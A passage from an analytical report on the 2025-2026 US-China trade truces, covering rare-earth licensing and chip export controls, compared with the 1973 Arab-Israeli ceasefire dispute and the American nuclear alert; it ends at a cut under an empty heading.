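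The London deal was mostly a Chinese success on the original question. Washington had at least sometimes said it wanted the controls lifted, but it settled for quicker permits under the same system. The negotiators left no better a record than they had in Geneva. Neither government had published the London text when CSIS wrote. CSIS reported that American officials dated the signing to 24 June, but Quartz's *The U.S. and China have reached a trade deal* reported that Trump said on 26 June that the United States had signed "yesterday". A White House official called the deal an "additional understanding" on how to carry out the Geneva agreement.

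### The second breakdown

The two sides met again in Stockholm at the end of July and extended the tariff cuts, which were due to expire in August. The White House's *Joint Statement on U.S.-China Economic and Trade Meeting in Stockholm* (2025) referred to "the commitments under the Geneva Joint Statement". Disputes over technology restrictions continued. On 29 August the Commerce Department withdrew a special authorisation from Intel, Samsung and SK Hynix chip plants in China, and MOFCOM protested that Washington was using export controls as a tool.

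A month later, on 29 September, BIS issued the Affiliates Rule. The United States keeps an Entity List of foreign organisations that cannot receive certain American goods without a licence. Previously, an unlisted subsidiary of a listed organisation was generally free to buy these goods. The new rule extended the restrictions to any company at least 50% owned by listed organisations (Jones Day, *BIS Suspends Affiliates Rule, China Pauses Rare Earth Export Controls*, 2025). If a listed firm owned 60% of an unlisted supplier, for example, sales of these goods to that supplier now needed a licence too. The department presented this as closing a loophole.

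The Affiliates Rule applied to listed firms from any country, and China's April licensing applied to buyers from any country, but each government treated the other's measure as an attack. If China's licensing was not a countermeasure against the United States because it named no country, then by the same reasoning the Affiliates Rule was not aimed at China.

On 9 October China announced much wider controls. One notice covered equipment for processing rare earths, and another added metals such as holmium and erbium, according to the law firm Pillsbury. *Ministry of Commerce Notice 2025 No. 61* (2025), translated by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), was the most ambitious. It required foreign companies to get Chinese approval before exporting certain goods made outside China, including chip and AI components, if these contained even traces of certain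 Chinese rare earths. BIS had used similar reasoning to claim authority over Huawei's chips, which were also foreign products, because of what had gone into them.

In the notice, the ministry cited national security. Three days later, it complained that Washington had introduced a string of new restrictions, including the Affiliates Rule, since trade talks in Madrid in September. Trump had already responded on 10 October by threatening an additional 100% tariff from 1 November, which would have raised the rate from 30% to 130%. He and Xi agreed in Busan on 30 October to suspend the new measures.

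| Step | What the government said it was answering | Did the Geneva text forbid it? |
|---|---|---|
| China keeps its April rare-earth licences after 14 May | Security and proliferation risks | Disputed |
| US guidance on Ascend chips, 13 May | Probable violations of existing US rules | No |
| US curbs on jet engines and chip software, late May | Slow mineral exports, according to press reports | No |
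| US Affiliates Rule, 29 September | A loophole in the Entity List | No |
| China's wider rare-earth controls, 9 October | Security risks, and later also new US restrictions | Probably not |
| US threat of an extra 100% tariff, 10 October | China's controls of 9 October | Not expressly |

The last two entries concern the countermeasures that China took in October and a new US duty of 100%. China had to carry out its promise by 14 May, so the promise could not have covered measures that did not exist until October, although an American lawyer could have argued that it did because "since April 2" had no end date. Washington had promised to suspend part of one particular duty, not to refrain from creating another, but the new duty would still have taken away everything that China had gained from the truce.

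### Misreading, bargaining or uncoordinated agencies

The simplest explanation of the first breakdown is that the two governments had different ideas of what they had agreed. CSIS attributed the trouble to "differing understandings" of the pledges. This explanation fits the dispute over rare earths fairly well. China met the deadline for the companies it had blacklisted by name, which it would have been unlikely to do if it had meant to ignore the clause. When the negotiators discussed licences specifically, they reached terms in two days.

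Still, China may have knowingly allowed the misreading. If the Americans made rare-earth exports a central demand in Geneva, Chinese negotiators knew what Washington expected and let it sign a sentence that did not include it. The ministry's refusal to answer Reuters on 15 May also counts against Beijing, because a government that was sure of its reading could easily have explained it. Officials may not yet have decided how to apply the clause, or they may equally have wanted to keep the question open while they saw how much bargaining power the licences gave them.

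Misreading explains much less of the second breakdown than of the first. By September, each government knew how the other would react to a new restriction. Beijing had called new chip controls a breach of the truce since May, and Washington had answered a shortage of rare earths with export curbs and a public accusation. That knowledge may have reduced suspicion, but the restrictions did harm whether or not they showed bad faith, because manufacturers need supplies such as magnets.

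The main rival explanation is that each side was collecting bargaining chips for the next meeting. The strongest evidence is that Washington imposed its curbs in late May, then gave most of them up within weeks in return for faster licences from China. CSIS called these curbs "seemingly intentionally fleeting" and contrasted them with the Biden administration's export controls, which were treated as permanent policy rather than something to trade. China never offered to abolish its licensing system. CSIS read this as growing confidence in the power that control of supply gave it, and feared that both governments were learning to hold on to every source of leverage.

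The timing of the October measures, three weeks before Trump and Xi met, is weak evidence that they were intended as bargaining leverage. Officials or leaders held talks at least every seven weeks between May and October, so almost any measure would have come shortly before a meeting. Trading a measure away later does not prove the original motive either, because a government may adopt a rule for security reasons and learn only afterwards how much the other side will concede to have it removed.

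Agencies may also have acted without the negotiators, and the Ascend guidance is the most likely case. BIS issued it together with the withdrawal of the Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule, a set of worldwide chip controls whose requirements were to take effect on 15 May, so the bureau had a deadline that week unrelated to Geneva. The joint statement also named no Commerce Department official to continue the talks. Geopolitechs reported that some American officials feared new technology restrictions would derail the talks, and the softened press release suggests that someone reconsidered.

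The explanation that a bureau acted alone fits the later steps less well. In late May the State and Commerce departments both acted against China in the same week, which looks more like a decision by the administration. BusinessWorld reported that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick then joined Bessent and Greer for the talks in London. He had therefore helped negotiate the truce before his department issued the Affiliates Rule in September, though he may not have foreseen China's reaction.

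China's cabinet, the State Council, approved the April controls, and He Lifeng, the negotiator, is one of its vice premiers. It is hard to believe that he had no influence over the system. But Hart's account of officials struggling with new paperwork is a plausible explanation for the slow processing of individual applications.

The first breakdown probably began with a real disagreement about one clause, made worse by a chip warning whose timing was partly due to an unrelated deadline. Washington's actions at the end of May and both sides' actions in the autumn are better described as retaliation than confusion. Whether October was also a miscalculation depends on what Chinese officials expected when they issued the controls. If they expected Trump to accept them quietly to protect his meeting with Xi, his response within a day showed that they had misjudged him. If they foresaw a threat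 like the one he made and wanted something to exchange for its withdrawal, they took a gamble that succeeded.

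## The Busan trade truce, October 2025 to December 2026

The Geneva truce had a single text, but after the Busan meeting each government published its own account of the deal. The White House published a detailed fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Strikes Deal on Economic and Trade Relations* (2025), on 1 November 2025. Two days earlier, MOFCOM had answered press enquiries with what the law firm Baker McKenzie called a "high-level statement", which listed the results of preparatory talks in Kuala Lumpur. Xinhua published those results in English in *China unveils outcomes of China-U.S. economic, trade talks in Kuala Lumpur* (2025).

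### Two accounts of one deal

| Subject | White House fact sheet | MOFCOM statement, from Xinhua | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rare-earth controls of 9 October 2025 | China suspends them worldwide | China suspends them for one year and will "study and refine specific plans" | Only China gives an end date |
| General licences for rare earths | China issues them for American users and their suppliers | No mention | American claim only |
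| Gallium, germanium and antimony | The same general licences cover them | No mention | American claim only |
| Soybeans | China buys 12 million metric tons in the last two months of 2025, then 25 million in each of 2026, 2027 and 2028 | The two sides agreed on "expanding agricultural product trade" | Only Washington gives amounts |
| Chip controls | Washington suspends the Affiliates Rule for one year; China ends its investigations of American chip companies | Washington suspends the Affiliates Rule for one year; the two sides agreed on "individual cases" involving companies | Neither text rules out new American chip controls |
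| Port fees | Washington suspends its measures for one year; China removes its countermeasures | Both sides suspend their measures for one year | "Remove" against "suspend" |
| Duration | Tariff suspension to 10 November 2026, soybeans to 2028, no end date for the licences | One year for each suspension | Washington expects some promises to last longer |
| TikTok and investment | No mention | China will "properly resolve" TikTok issues; Washington made "positive commitments" on investment | Chinese claim only |

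The US and Chinese accounts differ most on general licences, which are standing permits that cover many shipments. The White House said these licences meant the "de facto removal" of China's controls, and added in its summary that China would "effectively eliminate" its current and proposed restrictions on rare earths. The ministry promised only to suspend the controls announced in October. The licensing system of April 2025, which had caused the first breakdown of the Geneva truce, therefore stayed in force under the Chinese text.

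Even the American account of which controls would be removed is unclear. The Japan Times (2025) reported that the fact sheet promised the removal of controls imposed in April 2025 and October 2022, but the White House page gives the period as "since 2023".

The difference over port fees could cause trouble when the truce ends. An American official who reads that China will "remove" its measures may think the removal is permanent, while a Chinese official expects to reinstate the measures once the American suspension lapses.

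### Soybeans and rare earths

China did not necessarily reject the items its statement left out. When a reporter asked about soybeans on 27 November 2025, the ministry referred to its earlier statement and gave no tonnage, according to MOFCOM's transcript (2025). But in September 2026 Bessent said that China was meeting its commitment to buy 25 million tonnes of soybeans that year, according to ChinaTechNews' *US, China extend trade truce to Jan 10* (2026). His only complaint was that China was falling short on a separate pledge to buy other American farm products. In November 2025 China also suspended its ban on selling gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States, although the ministry's statement had not mentioned them.

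The rare-earth part of the deal went worse. By July 2026, officials in the White House and the Office of the US Trade Representative had concluded that China was not carrying out the deal as Washington understood it, according to a Bloomberg report relayed by the Thai outlet Bangkokbiznews. They said licensing was still slow, complicated and opaque. Applied Materials, which makes chipmaking equipment, sent executives to Beijing to ask why it could not get its materials. American negotiators had also failed to get China's rare-earth obligations in writing, which left Beijing free to interpret them.

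One reason for the contrast may be that soybean shipments are easy to count, whereas the two governments never agreed how quickly China should license magnet exports. Another may be that buying soybeans was a small concession for China. Control over rare earths is its best source of leverage, so it would have had a motive to hold back even if the text had been precise.

Some of the American evidence is also ambiguous. Officials at a Pentagon meeting heard that several defence contractors had missed delivery dates because they lacked rare-earth magnets. But China has a separate ban on selling American military users goods that have both civilian and military uses, and the London deal of June 2025 had already left out some minerals with military uses. A missile maker's shortage may therefore result from a ban that China never agreed to lift.

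Magnet export figures suggest a problem specific to the United States. China exported a record 41,892 tonnes between January and August 2026, but only 9.6% went to American buyers (about 4,000 tonnes, or 500 a month). That was the lowest share in the series, according to a German stock-market site's *US-China-Handelsfrieden* (2026), which cites the Critical Minerals Journal. Because total exports were so high, an overworked licensing office is unlikely to explain the low American share. Chinese officials may have been holding back American orders, but American companies may also have been buying elsewhere. American defence contractors had a reason to switch early, because Washington bars them from using magnets made in China from 1 January 2027.

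The American officials decided not to retaliate, and most avoided criticising China in public. Bangkokbiznews reported that they feared a new trade war would hurt the economy and the stock market before the November midterm elections, spoil Xi's state visit in September and lead China to restrict rare earths further. Some worried that their silence would make Washington look unwilling to fight and encourage Beijing to ask for more. Beijing replied that its controls followed international trade rules and that the United States was the one breaking the agreement by restricting Chinese companies and technology.

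### New restrictions in the first half of 2026

At first, American chip policy moved in China's favour. In January BIS began considering sales of Nvidia's H200 and similar chips to China case by case, according to its *Department of Commerce Revises License Review Policy for Semiconductors Exported to China* (2026).

On 31 May BIS issued guidance that Chinese-owned companies abroad also needed licences for advanced chips. The law firm Greenberg Traurig's *‘Enforcement Pause’ Has Limits* (2026) describes the guidance as clarifying a rule from November 2023. MOFCOM objected to "discriminatory measures" on 4 June, but it did not accuse Washington of breaking the truce in the remarks printed in Global Times' *China urges US to correct erroneous practices* (2026).

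The two governments then targeted individual companies. The Pentagon labelled leading Chinese technology firms as linked to China's military. *US-China rare earth clash 2.0?* (Seth, 2026) reported that on 22 June China put ten American companies on its export control list and barred 46 from government procurement. The ten included the rare-earth companies MP Materials and USA Rare Earth. Chinese exporters may no longer sell the ten companies goods with military uses, and nobody in another country may pass such goods from China on to them.

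The White House fact sheet had said China would suspend or remove its earlier listings of American companies. It did not say China would stop adding companies, and Washington had not promised to keep Chinese companies off the Pentagon's list. Each government could therefore punish the other's companies and still claim to be keeping the truce.

### The September extension

On 23 September, Bessent announced that the truce would be extended to 10 January 2027. He said he and He Lifeng had discussed "a bigger deal as opposed to just a series of smaller things", but he did not promise to finish one by January. China welcomed the extension and said the two sides would discuss tariff cuts on $30 billion of goods and set up a working group on agriculture, according to The Straits Times' *China says US trade truce extension creates space to advance talks* (2026). Beijing put the extension into effect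 on 9 November, a day before the deadline, by prolonging its own suspensions, AsiaOne's *China extends US trade truce by 2 months* (2026) reported.

In a video call that month, Bessent and Greer again complained to He that magnets were arriving too slowly. He replied by raising "serious concerns" about recent American restrictions, according to an AFP report in The Standard (2026).

### The chip rule of 16 November

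On 16 November BIS released a rule on renting computing power. American law already required a licence to send the most advanced AI chips to Chinese companies anywhere in the world, but a Chinese company could instead pay a foreign data centre to run its AI programs on such chips.

The rule now requires a licence to supply chips to any data centre outside the United States that gives Chinese companies more than a set amount of computing power. BIS set the limit at 12 million units of "total processing performance", according to The National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). TechCrunch calculated that this equals about 750 Nvidia H100 or H200 chips, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). A Japanese data centre could therefore rent 600 of these chips to a Chinese company without exceeding the limit,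 but not 800. Linked data centres count together, so an operator cannot avoid the rule by splitting 800 chips evenly between two buildings that share the work.

The rule can also apply to a data centre years after it buys its chips, if it starts renting enough of them to Chinese companies. Data centres already renting out that many have 90 days to get a licence. BIS will consider applications case by case, according to The Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026). The rule exempts the recommendation systems that online shops and social media use, and Chinese companies may still rent chips inside the United States. Most shipments of advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil now also need a licence, because BIS thinks smugglers are more likely to divert chips there.

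Before the rule, the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, forecast that overseas rental would provide nearly a third of China's advanced computing power by the end of 2027, and smuggling another 7%. Bloomberg reported the estimates in *US Chip Curbs Force Xi To Weigh Response Before Trump Summit*, published by NDTV Profit. How much computing power China actually loses will depend on how many licences BIS grants and how well it enforces the rule.

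Washington said it was closing a loophole. BIS (2026) wrote in its press release that the rule would stop companies from circumventing "existing restrictions", and Representative John Moolenaar praised the rule in the Select Committee on the CCP's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026). On this view, the United States had made no new promises in Busan, and the rule did not take anything away.

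The bureau's own record makes this hard to accept. *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), by the law firm WilmerHale, calls the rule a significant policy shift. It reports that the bureau had previously advised that its export rules did not cover "the service of providing computational capacity", because the provider ships nothing to the customer. It also reports that the bureau had lobbied for a law on remote access, apparently believing that it needed new powers. The aim of keeping advanced computing from Chinese companies was old, but the ban covered business that the bureau had told companies was legal.

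A new US restriction does not necessarily break the truce, because in the Busan texts Washington suspended only the Affiliates Rule and made no promise about future chip controls.

### What Beijing thought Washington had promised

MOFCOM nevertheless accused Washington of departing from "the important consensus reached by the two heads of state", as Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026) translated it. The Straits Times' *China warns US of retaliation over new AI chip restrictions* translated the word for "consensus" as "understandings", which sounds less like a settled agreement. The ministry did not say when the presidents had reached this consensus or what they had said about chips.

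NDTV Profit described a "tacit understanding" in which Washington held off new technology restrictions while China kept critical minerals flowing. If so, both governments were relying on an unwritten part of the bargain. Washington complained that too few magnets were arriving and Beijing complained about new chip controls, but no published text sets a quantity of magnets or forbids new chip controls.

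Either side could also easily imagine a tacit bargain. American officials may have held back new controls in early 2026 because they wanted good relations before the summits, and Chinese officials may have taken that restraint as a promise. It is also possible that someone gave a private assurance, and the public evidence does not show which happened.

### The minerals extension of 24 November

China threatened countermeasures only "should the US side insist on going its own way", which left it room to do nothing. It could also retaliate easily by letting its suspension of the ban on selling gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States expire as scheduled on 27 November, which would restore the ban.

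On 24 November MOFCOM extended the suspension of its ban on mineral exports to the US to 27 January 2027. China had imposed the ban in December 2024 in response to the Biden administration's chip controls (The Straits Times, *China extends pause on US minerals ban to maintain truce*, 2026). The extension also covers superhard materials and keeps stricter reviews of graphite exports on hold, according to VOA (2026).

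Bonnie Glaser of the German Marshall Fund, a Washington think tank, told VOA that this was "not an elimination of China's export-control regime". Exporters still need licences, and the ban on sales to American military users remains. This is far from the "de facto removal" the White House announced a year earlier.

On the same day, a subsidiary of China Southern Airlines announced an order for 50 Boeing jets, the largest from a Chinese airline since 2017. The order helped meet a pledge from the presidents' May summit, according to Hindustan Times' *China plays long game on US chip retaliation after Nvidia whiplash*.

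The day before, Nvidia had reinstated its co-founder Jensen Huang as chief executive after Trump lobbied for his return. Huang, who had resigned in a scandal earlier in the month, is a prominent opponent of chip controls against China. Dennis Wilder, a former CIA official, thought Beijing had probably planned the extension before Huang's return but may have announced it early to send Trump a message. There is no evidence that the two events were connected.

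### The tariff proposal of 25 November

On 25 November Washington proposed new tariffs on several trading partners, including 20% on Chinese goods, and warned that the Chinese rate could double. Greer told CNBC that "China understands that we're going to have some level of tariffs" and that the proposal "falls within that understanding". Washington was also offering exemptions on about $30 billion of goods. MOFCOM urged the United States to correct its "erroneous practices" and reserved the right to respond.

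Greer's claim makes some sense given the earlier tariffs. The Busan truce had left in place two American tariffs on Chinese goods, the 10% general tariff and 10 points of the fentanyl tariff, totalling 20%. The US Supreme Court struck down tariffs based on emergency powers, including both of these, on 20 February 2026. On 11 March, Washington opened an investigation into excess manufacturing capacity in 16 economies, which could give it another legal basis for tariffs. If the new 20% replaces what the court removed, Chinese exporters will face roughly the tariff level Beijing accepted in Busan.

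This argument does not extend to 40%, which would be higher than the 30% that Chinese goods faced under the Geneva truce. Beijing could also object to 20%, on the grounds that it had agreed to tolerate particular tariffs for a limited time and did not have to accept replacements when an American court cancelled them.

Each government was now using an unwritten understanding to defend its actions. Greer said it allowed a new tariff, and MOFCOM said it ruled out new chip controls. Both could be right, because the presidents may have accepted some tariffs and also expected a pause in technology restrictions. Neither side can prove its version without a shared record.

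### Why the truce had lasted until late November

Both Busan texts suspended China's wider rare-earth controls and the American Affiliates Rule, and neither government had revived its measure, so each side could object to the other's new measures without declaring the truce over. Zhao Minghao of Fudan University told Bloomberg that Beijing was keeping the chip dispute separate from the truce, and that it "retains a re-escalation switch" if Washington goes further.

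The presidents' meetings also helped, because with three summits in 2026 and a fourth planned, officials on both sides usually had one they did not want to disrupt. In Shenzhen, Xi said the two sides should manage disagreements they could not resolve immediately "to prevent conflicts from escalating", according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*. The summit produced no start date for the tariff cuts on $30 billion of goods.

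But governments still apply pressure while they hold talks. The chip rule took effect on 19 November, the day of the Shenzhen talks, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). Dan Wang of the consultancy Eurasia Group told AFP that the tariff proposal would not surprise Beijing, because such moves had "become a pattern before every major top leader summit". If Chinese officials expect a threat before each meeting, they are less likely to take one as a sign that Washington wants to end the truce, but they may also fail to recognise a serious threat.

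Each country can do serious harm to the other. China produces 99% of the world's primary low-purity gallium and about 80% of its natural graphite, according to the US Geological Survey, while Chinese AI companies depend heavily on American chips. Whichever country starts a round of retaliation would therefore be hurt too, but both governments are trying to end this dependence. Trump said in mid-November that the United States would have all the rare earths it needs in ten months. Brian Wong of the University of Hong Kong said that China wanted to stop relying on the United States within two to three years. If Chinese leaders believed Trump's forecast, they would have a reason to use their leverage before it disappeared. But they may well doubt it, because ten months is very little time to build mines and magnet factories.

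Domestic politics gave both presidents reasons to be cautious. Xi faces a Communist Party congress in October 2027 and is still removing senior officials, so he gains from stable relations abroad. In July, American officials listed the midterm elections and Xi's state visit among their reasons for restraint, and both had passed by mid-November. The chip rule came 13 days after the elections, which the Republicans lost. That timing is consistent with the two events having held Washington back, but the Nvidia scandal also strengthened calls for tougher controls that month.

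Beijing gave Washington some benefit of the doubt. Zhou Mi, a researcher at China's Commerce Ministry, said that American agencies had "different practices" and that China was "having some patience" while Washington decided what it wanted. But Bessent and Rubio, whose departments helped draft the chip rule, sat beside Trump in Shenzhen. If Beijing comes to see the rule as Trump's own policy, it will have less reason to wait.

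### What could change in January

Several deadlines fall close together:

- Around the end of December 2026: Greer expects to finish the investigation behind the proposed tariff.
- Early January 2027: the new Congress takes office.
- 10 January: the truce expires, including China's suspension of its wider rare-earth controls, port fees and sanctions on some American companies.
- 19 January: BIS stops accepting comments on the chip rule.
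- 27 January: China's suspension of the gallium, germanium and antimony ban expires.
- 17 February: the 90 days run out for data centres that already serve Chinese companies.

Another extension would be simple, since each government would only have to extend its own suspensions. If they do nothing, the truce ends, and many of the measures from the autumn of 2025 can return without a new decision. *US-China-Handelsfrieden* reports that in early December the US Trade Representative's office was still demanding concrete action on farm purchases, rare earths and other critical minerals. The two sides had not yet completed the tariff cuts.

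Congress may make a compromise harder. William Yang of the International Crisis Group said Democrats were signalling a strong push for stricter controls on advanced chips. A 40% tariff or another chip rule would also test Beijing's patience.

Zhou said China's response to the existing rule would depend on how much it harmed Chinese companies. The harm will be hard to judge before 17 February, because data centres can keep serving their Chinese customers while they apply for licences. Beijing must therefore decide what to do on 10 and 27 January before it knows how strictly Washington will enforce the rule.

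## The October 1973 ceasefire and the American nuclear alert

The United States and China have so far used tariffs and licences in their disputes over the trade truce. In October 1973, a dispute over a ceasefire led the United States to put its nuclear forces on alert against the Soviet Union in less than three days.

Egypt and Syria had attacked Israel on 6 October to recover land it had taken in 1967. The Soviet Union flew weapons to the Arab armies, and the United States flew them to Israel. After early Arab gains, Israeli troops crossed the Suez Canal and threatened to cut off Egypt's Third Army, about 20,000 soldiers on the eastern bank. Egypt's president, Anwar Sadat, badly wanted a ceasefire, so the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, invited the US secretary of state, Henry Kissinger, to Moscow.

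### The bargain in Moscow

Brezhnev and Kissinger drafted a ceasefire text in one afternoon, on 21 October, and the UN Security Council adopted it early the next day as Resolution 338. It called for the armies to stop firing within 12 hours, in the positions they then occupied, and for peace talks "under appropriate auspices".

The resolution provided no observers and drew no ceasefire line. Israel had been keeping the exact location of its forces secret for days, according to *The October War and U.S. Policy* (Burr, 2003), a collection of declassified American records. If fighting resumed, nobody would be able to show where each army should have stopped.

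Brezhnev and Kissinger also disagreed about the superpowers' role in the peace talks. Brezhnev took "auspices" to mean that both would participate actively. Kissinger said they would join only in the opening phase and at critical points, and privately wanted to keep Moscow out of the settlement. Brezhnev also came away believing that the two governments had jointly guaranteed the ceasefire. When Sadat appealed to this guarantee two days later, President Nixon replied that Washington had guaranteed only its efforts to reach a settlement.

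Kissinger was in less of a hurry than he let Brezhnev think. He had told American defence officials that his trip would delay a ceasefire by a few days, giving Israel time to advance. After agreeing with Brezhnev that the UN Security Council should vote by midnight, he cabled the American ambassador there to proceed at a "deliberate pace".

### What Kissinger told the Israelis

A communications breakdown delayed Kissinger's messages to Israel about the deal by several hours. To compensate, he sent word to the Israeli ambassador in Washington that the United States "could accept Israel's taking slightly longer" than 12 hours to stop fighting. The cable appears in *Richardson, Schlesinger, and Rumsfeld*, the Defense Department's official history of the period.

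In Tel Aviv on 22 October, hours before the ceasefire deadline, Kissinger told Prime Minister Golda Meir that Washington would make no violent protest if something happened during the night, while he was flying home. Meir said that Israel would not stop if the Egyptians didn't. "Even if they do," Kissinger replied.

Kissinger later admitted to a "sinking feeling" that he might have emboldened the Israelis. He seems to have expected them to use a few extra hours to improve their positions. On 1 November he complained to Meir that she had not told him what Israel intended, and said he had had no reason to think another 12 or 24 hours would be decisive. But the Israeli chief of staff had given him a strong hint at a briefing on the afternoon of 22 October. He told Kissinger that his forces had not managed to finish the Egyptian Third Army and thought they could do so in two or three days, and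 Kissinger did not warn him against trying.

### The ceasefire collapses

The fighting stopped on the evening of 22 October, about 20 minutes after the ceasefire deadline. It is still unclear which side fired first that night, but Israel then sent large amounts of equipment across the canal and surrounded the Third Army. Meir told the American ambassador the next day that she had ordered her troops to keep fighting until the Egyptians stopped.

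Brezhnev suspected that Kissinger had made a secret deal in Tel Aviv. In *Letter From Soviet General Secretary Brezhnev to President Nixon* (Brezhnev, 1973), sent over the Moscow-Washington hotline, he wrote of Israel's "treachery" and told Nixon that the reason it had been allowed "is more obvious to you". He reminded Nixon that they had pledged "jointly as guarantor-countries" to see the ceasefire resolution carried out.

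Brezhnev was partly right. Kissinger had given Israel permission to keep fighting past the ceasefire deadline, though there is no evidence that he approved encircling an army. In November Kissinger told Meir, "They assume collusion," and explained that the fixed deadline, his visit and the Israeli advance together made Brezhnev look like a fool.

The ceasefire had not specified a line, so Moscow and Washington now disputed which positions the armies should return to. Brezhnev proposed the positions they had held when the Security Council voted. Kissinger thought this was a ploy to push Israel further back, since the vote came 12 hours before the deadline and Israel had been advancing in between. Resolution 339, which the council passed on 23 October, instead used the positions held when the ceasefire took effect. It also provided for UN observers, but they would arrive too late to see where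 the armies had been. Washington voted for the resolution, but the next day Kissinger told the Israeli ambassador that he had instructed the American delegation "to delay and confuse" the question of returning to the original line.

### Brezhnev's letter of 24 October

Sadat then asked for American and Soviet troops to enforce the ceasefire. Kissinger told the Soviet ambassador, Anatoly Dobrynin, that Washington would veto any resolution to send them. At about 9:35 that evening Dobrynin telephoned with a new letter from Brezhnev to Nixon, which the State Department has published as *Message From Soviet General Secretary Brezhnev to President Nixon* (1973).

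In a letter to Nixon, Brezhnev proposed that the Soviet Union and the United States send troops to Egypt together. He wrote that if Nixon found this impossible, Moscow would have "urgently to consider the question of taking appropriate steps unilaterally". Most of the letter is about joint action, and Brezhnev twice mentioned an understanding with Nixon that they would act together.

Kissinger read Brezhnev's letter as an ultimatum and found even the salutation peremptory. Brezhnev had opened his earlier hotline letter with "Esteemed Mr. President" but now wrote only "Mr. President". According to Burr, Brezhnev was copying Kissinger, who had addressed him the day before as plain "Mr. Secretary General".

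Washington and Moscow also had different information about whether the fighting had stopped. American reports described the front as quiet by the end of the day. Brezhnev was getting urgent pleas from Sadat and slow information from his own side, and he believed the Israeli offensive was continuing.

### The night meeting and DEFCON 3

Nixon was in bed, and his chief of staff, Alexander Haig, refused to wake him. Congress was moving towards impeachment four days after Nixon had the Watergate special prosecutor fired, and he had been distraught on the telephone earlier that evening. Nixon wrote in his memoirs that he had asked Kissinger and Haig to plan a firm reaction, possibly including a military alert, but Burr concludes that Nixon took no part and did not see the letter until the next day.

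Seven officials, none of them elected, met in the White House Situation Room at about 10:40 pm. Kissinger wondered whether Moscow had invited him to negotiate as a charade, planning to exploit the first Israeli violation. Before the meeting, he had told Haig that the Soviets were taking advantage of Watergate because they had found "a cripple facing impeachment".

A simpler explanation was that Brezhnev thought Washington had cheated him. The defence secretary, James Schlesinger, suggested the next day that the Soviets might suspect American duplicity, even though he did not know what Kissinger had told the Israelis.

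Military intelligence seemed to support the more alarming interpretation. The Soviet airlift to Egypt had paused, and the officials feared that Moscow wanted the planes to carry troops. During the night they also learned that some East German units were on alert and that transport aircraft were preparing to fly from Budapest to Egypt.

At 11:41 pm, about two hours after Dobrynin's call, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff ordered American forces worldwide to DEFCON 3. Defence conditions run from 5 (normal peacetime readiness) to 1 (readiness for immediate war). DEFCON 3 put nuclear-armed units on their highest peacetime alert, one level below readiness for imminent use. The officials also alerted the 82nd Airborne Division and moved aircraft carriers towards the eastern Mediterranean.

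Kissinger wanted Moscow to notice the alert but hoped to keep it from the public. The press learned of it almost at once, and The New York Times soon explained to readers what a DEFCON was, as the National Security Archive recounts. America's NATO allies heard of the alert more than seven hours after the order.

### Two agreements that each side could cite

The written reply to Brezhnev, in Nixon's name, reached the Soviet embassy at 5:40 am, six hours after the alert began. In it, Kissinger's group rejected a joint force and offered to send a few American and Soviet non-combat personnel to help the UN observers. They said that unilateral action would have "incalculable consequences" and would violate two agreements Brezhnev had signed with Nixon.

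The American reply cited the Basic Principles of May 1972, which the United Nations had circulated to its members. In them, the two powers promised to do their utmost to avoid military confrontations and recognised that seeking "unilateral advantage" at the other's expense was inconsistent with good relations. The reply left out the clause on unilateral advantage. Kissinger could hardly rely on that clause, because he had told Meir on 22 October that his strategy was to "keep the Arabs down and the Russians down". Moscow was also pursuing its own advantage in the region.

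The other was the agreement of June 1973, reproduced in Alpha History's *Agreement on the Prevention of Nuclear War* (1973). In Article II, which the Americans cited, each side promised not to threaten or use force against the other, the other's allies or third countries where this might endanger peace. Article IV required them to begin "urgent consultations" if relations appeared to risk nuclear conflict. Article VI preserved the right of self-defence and existing obligations to allies.

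A Soviet lawyer could have reversed this argument by saying that Brezhnev was consulting Washington when he proposed joint action and asked for an immediate answer, and that Washington made a threat by putting its nuclear forces on alert before answering him. An American lawyer would have replied that Brezhnev's statement that he might send troops alone was not consultation.

The two governments had been consulting for days by letter, telephone and hotline, but mainly to press demands and deny accusations. The duty to consult did not require either government to tell the other what it had said to its ally, and neither agreement provided a neutral source of facts about the fighting.

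### How Moscow reacted

Soviet intelligence soon reported the alert, and the Politburo, the small group that ran the Soviet Union, met in Moscow in the late morning. The Christian Science Monitor's *Nuclear Showdown as Nixon Slept* is a first-hand account by a Foreign Ministry official who attended, apparently Victor Israelyan. In *Inside the Kremlin During the Yom Kippur War*, Israelyan describes his work on a task force that took notes and drafted letters for the Politburo.

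By this account, Brezhnev was indignant. He asked why the Americans thought he was threatening them, since he believed his letter was about joint action. Yuri Andropov, the head of the KGB, said that the Soviet Union should have answered mobilisation with mobilisation. The defence minister, Andrei Grechko, wanted to call up 50,000 to 70,000 men and suggested occupying the Golan Heights. Foreign Minister Andrei Gromyko and Prime Minister Alexei Kosygin opposed sending troops, and even Grechko conceded that the army was not ready for immediate action.

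Brezhnev asked what would happen if they did not respond to the alert. "Nixon became too nervous; let us cool him down," he said, and most of the others agreed.

Brezhnev's reply ignored the American warning about unilateral action. He announced that he had sent 70 observers to Cairo and offered to cooperate with American ones. Dobrynin (1973) reported in *Record of a Conversation with US Secretary of State H. Kissinger* that Kissinger was clearly satisfied and said he had hoped for such a reaction but had not been sure of it. Dobrynin had called angrily that morning to ask why Washington was creating the impression of a crisis. Kissinger told him, misleadingly, that domestic considerations had been decisive, and promised to cancel the alert the next day.

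On 25 October the Security Council passed Resolution 340, which demanded an immediate and complete ceasefire and created a UN force to supervise it. The Third Army was still trapped. On the night of 26 October Kissinger told the Israeli ambassador that Israel would "not be permitted to destroy the army", and Israel agreed to let non-military supplies through.

Nobody settled where the line of 22 October had been. Egypt kept demanding that Israel return to it, while Meir maintained that its location could not be determined. On 11 November Egyptian and Israeli officers signed a six-point agreement that made the question part of a wider negotiation on separating the armies.

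### Was the Soviet threat real?

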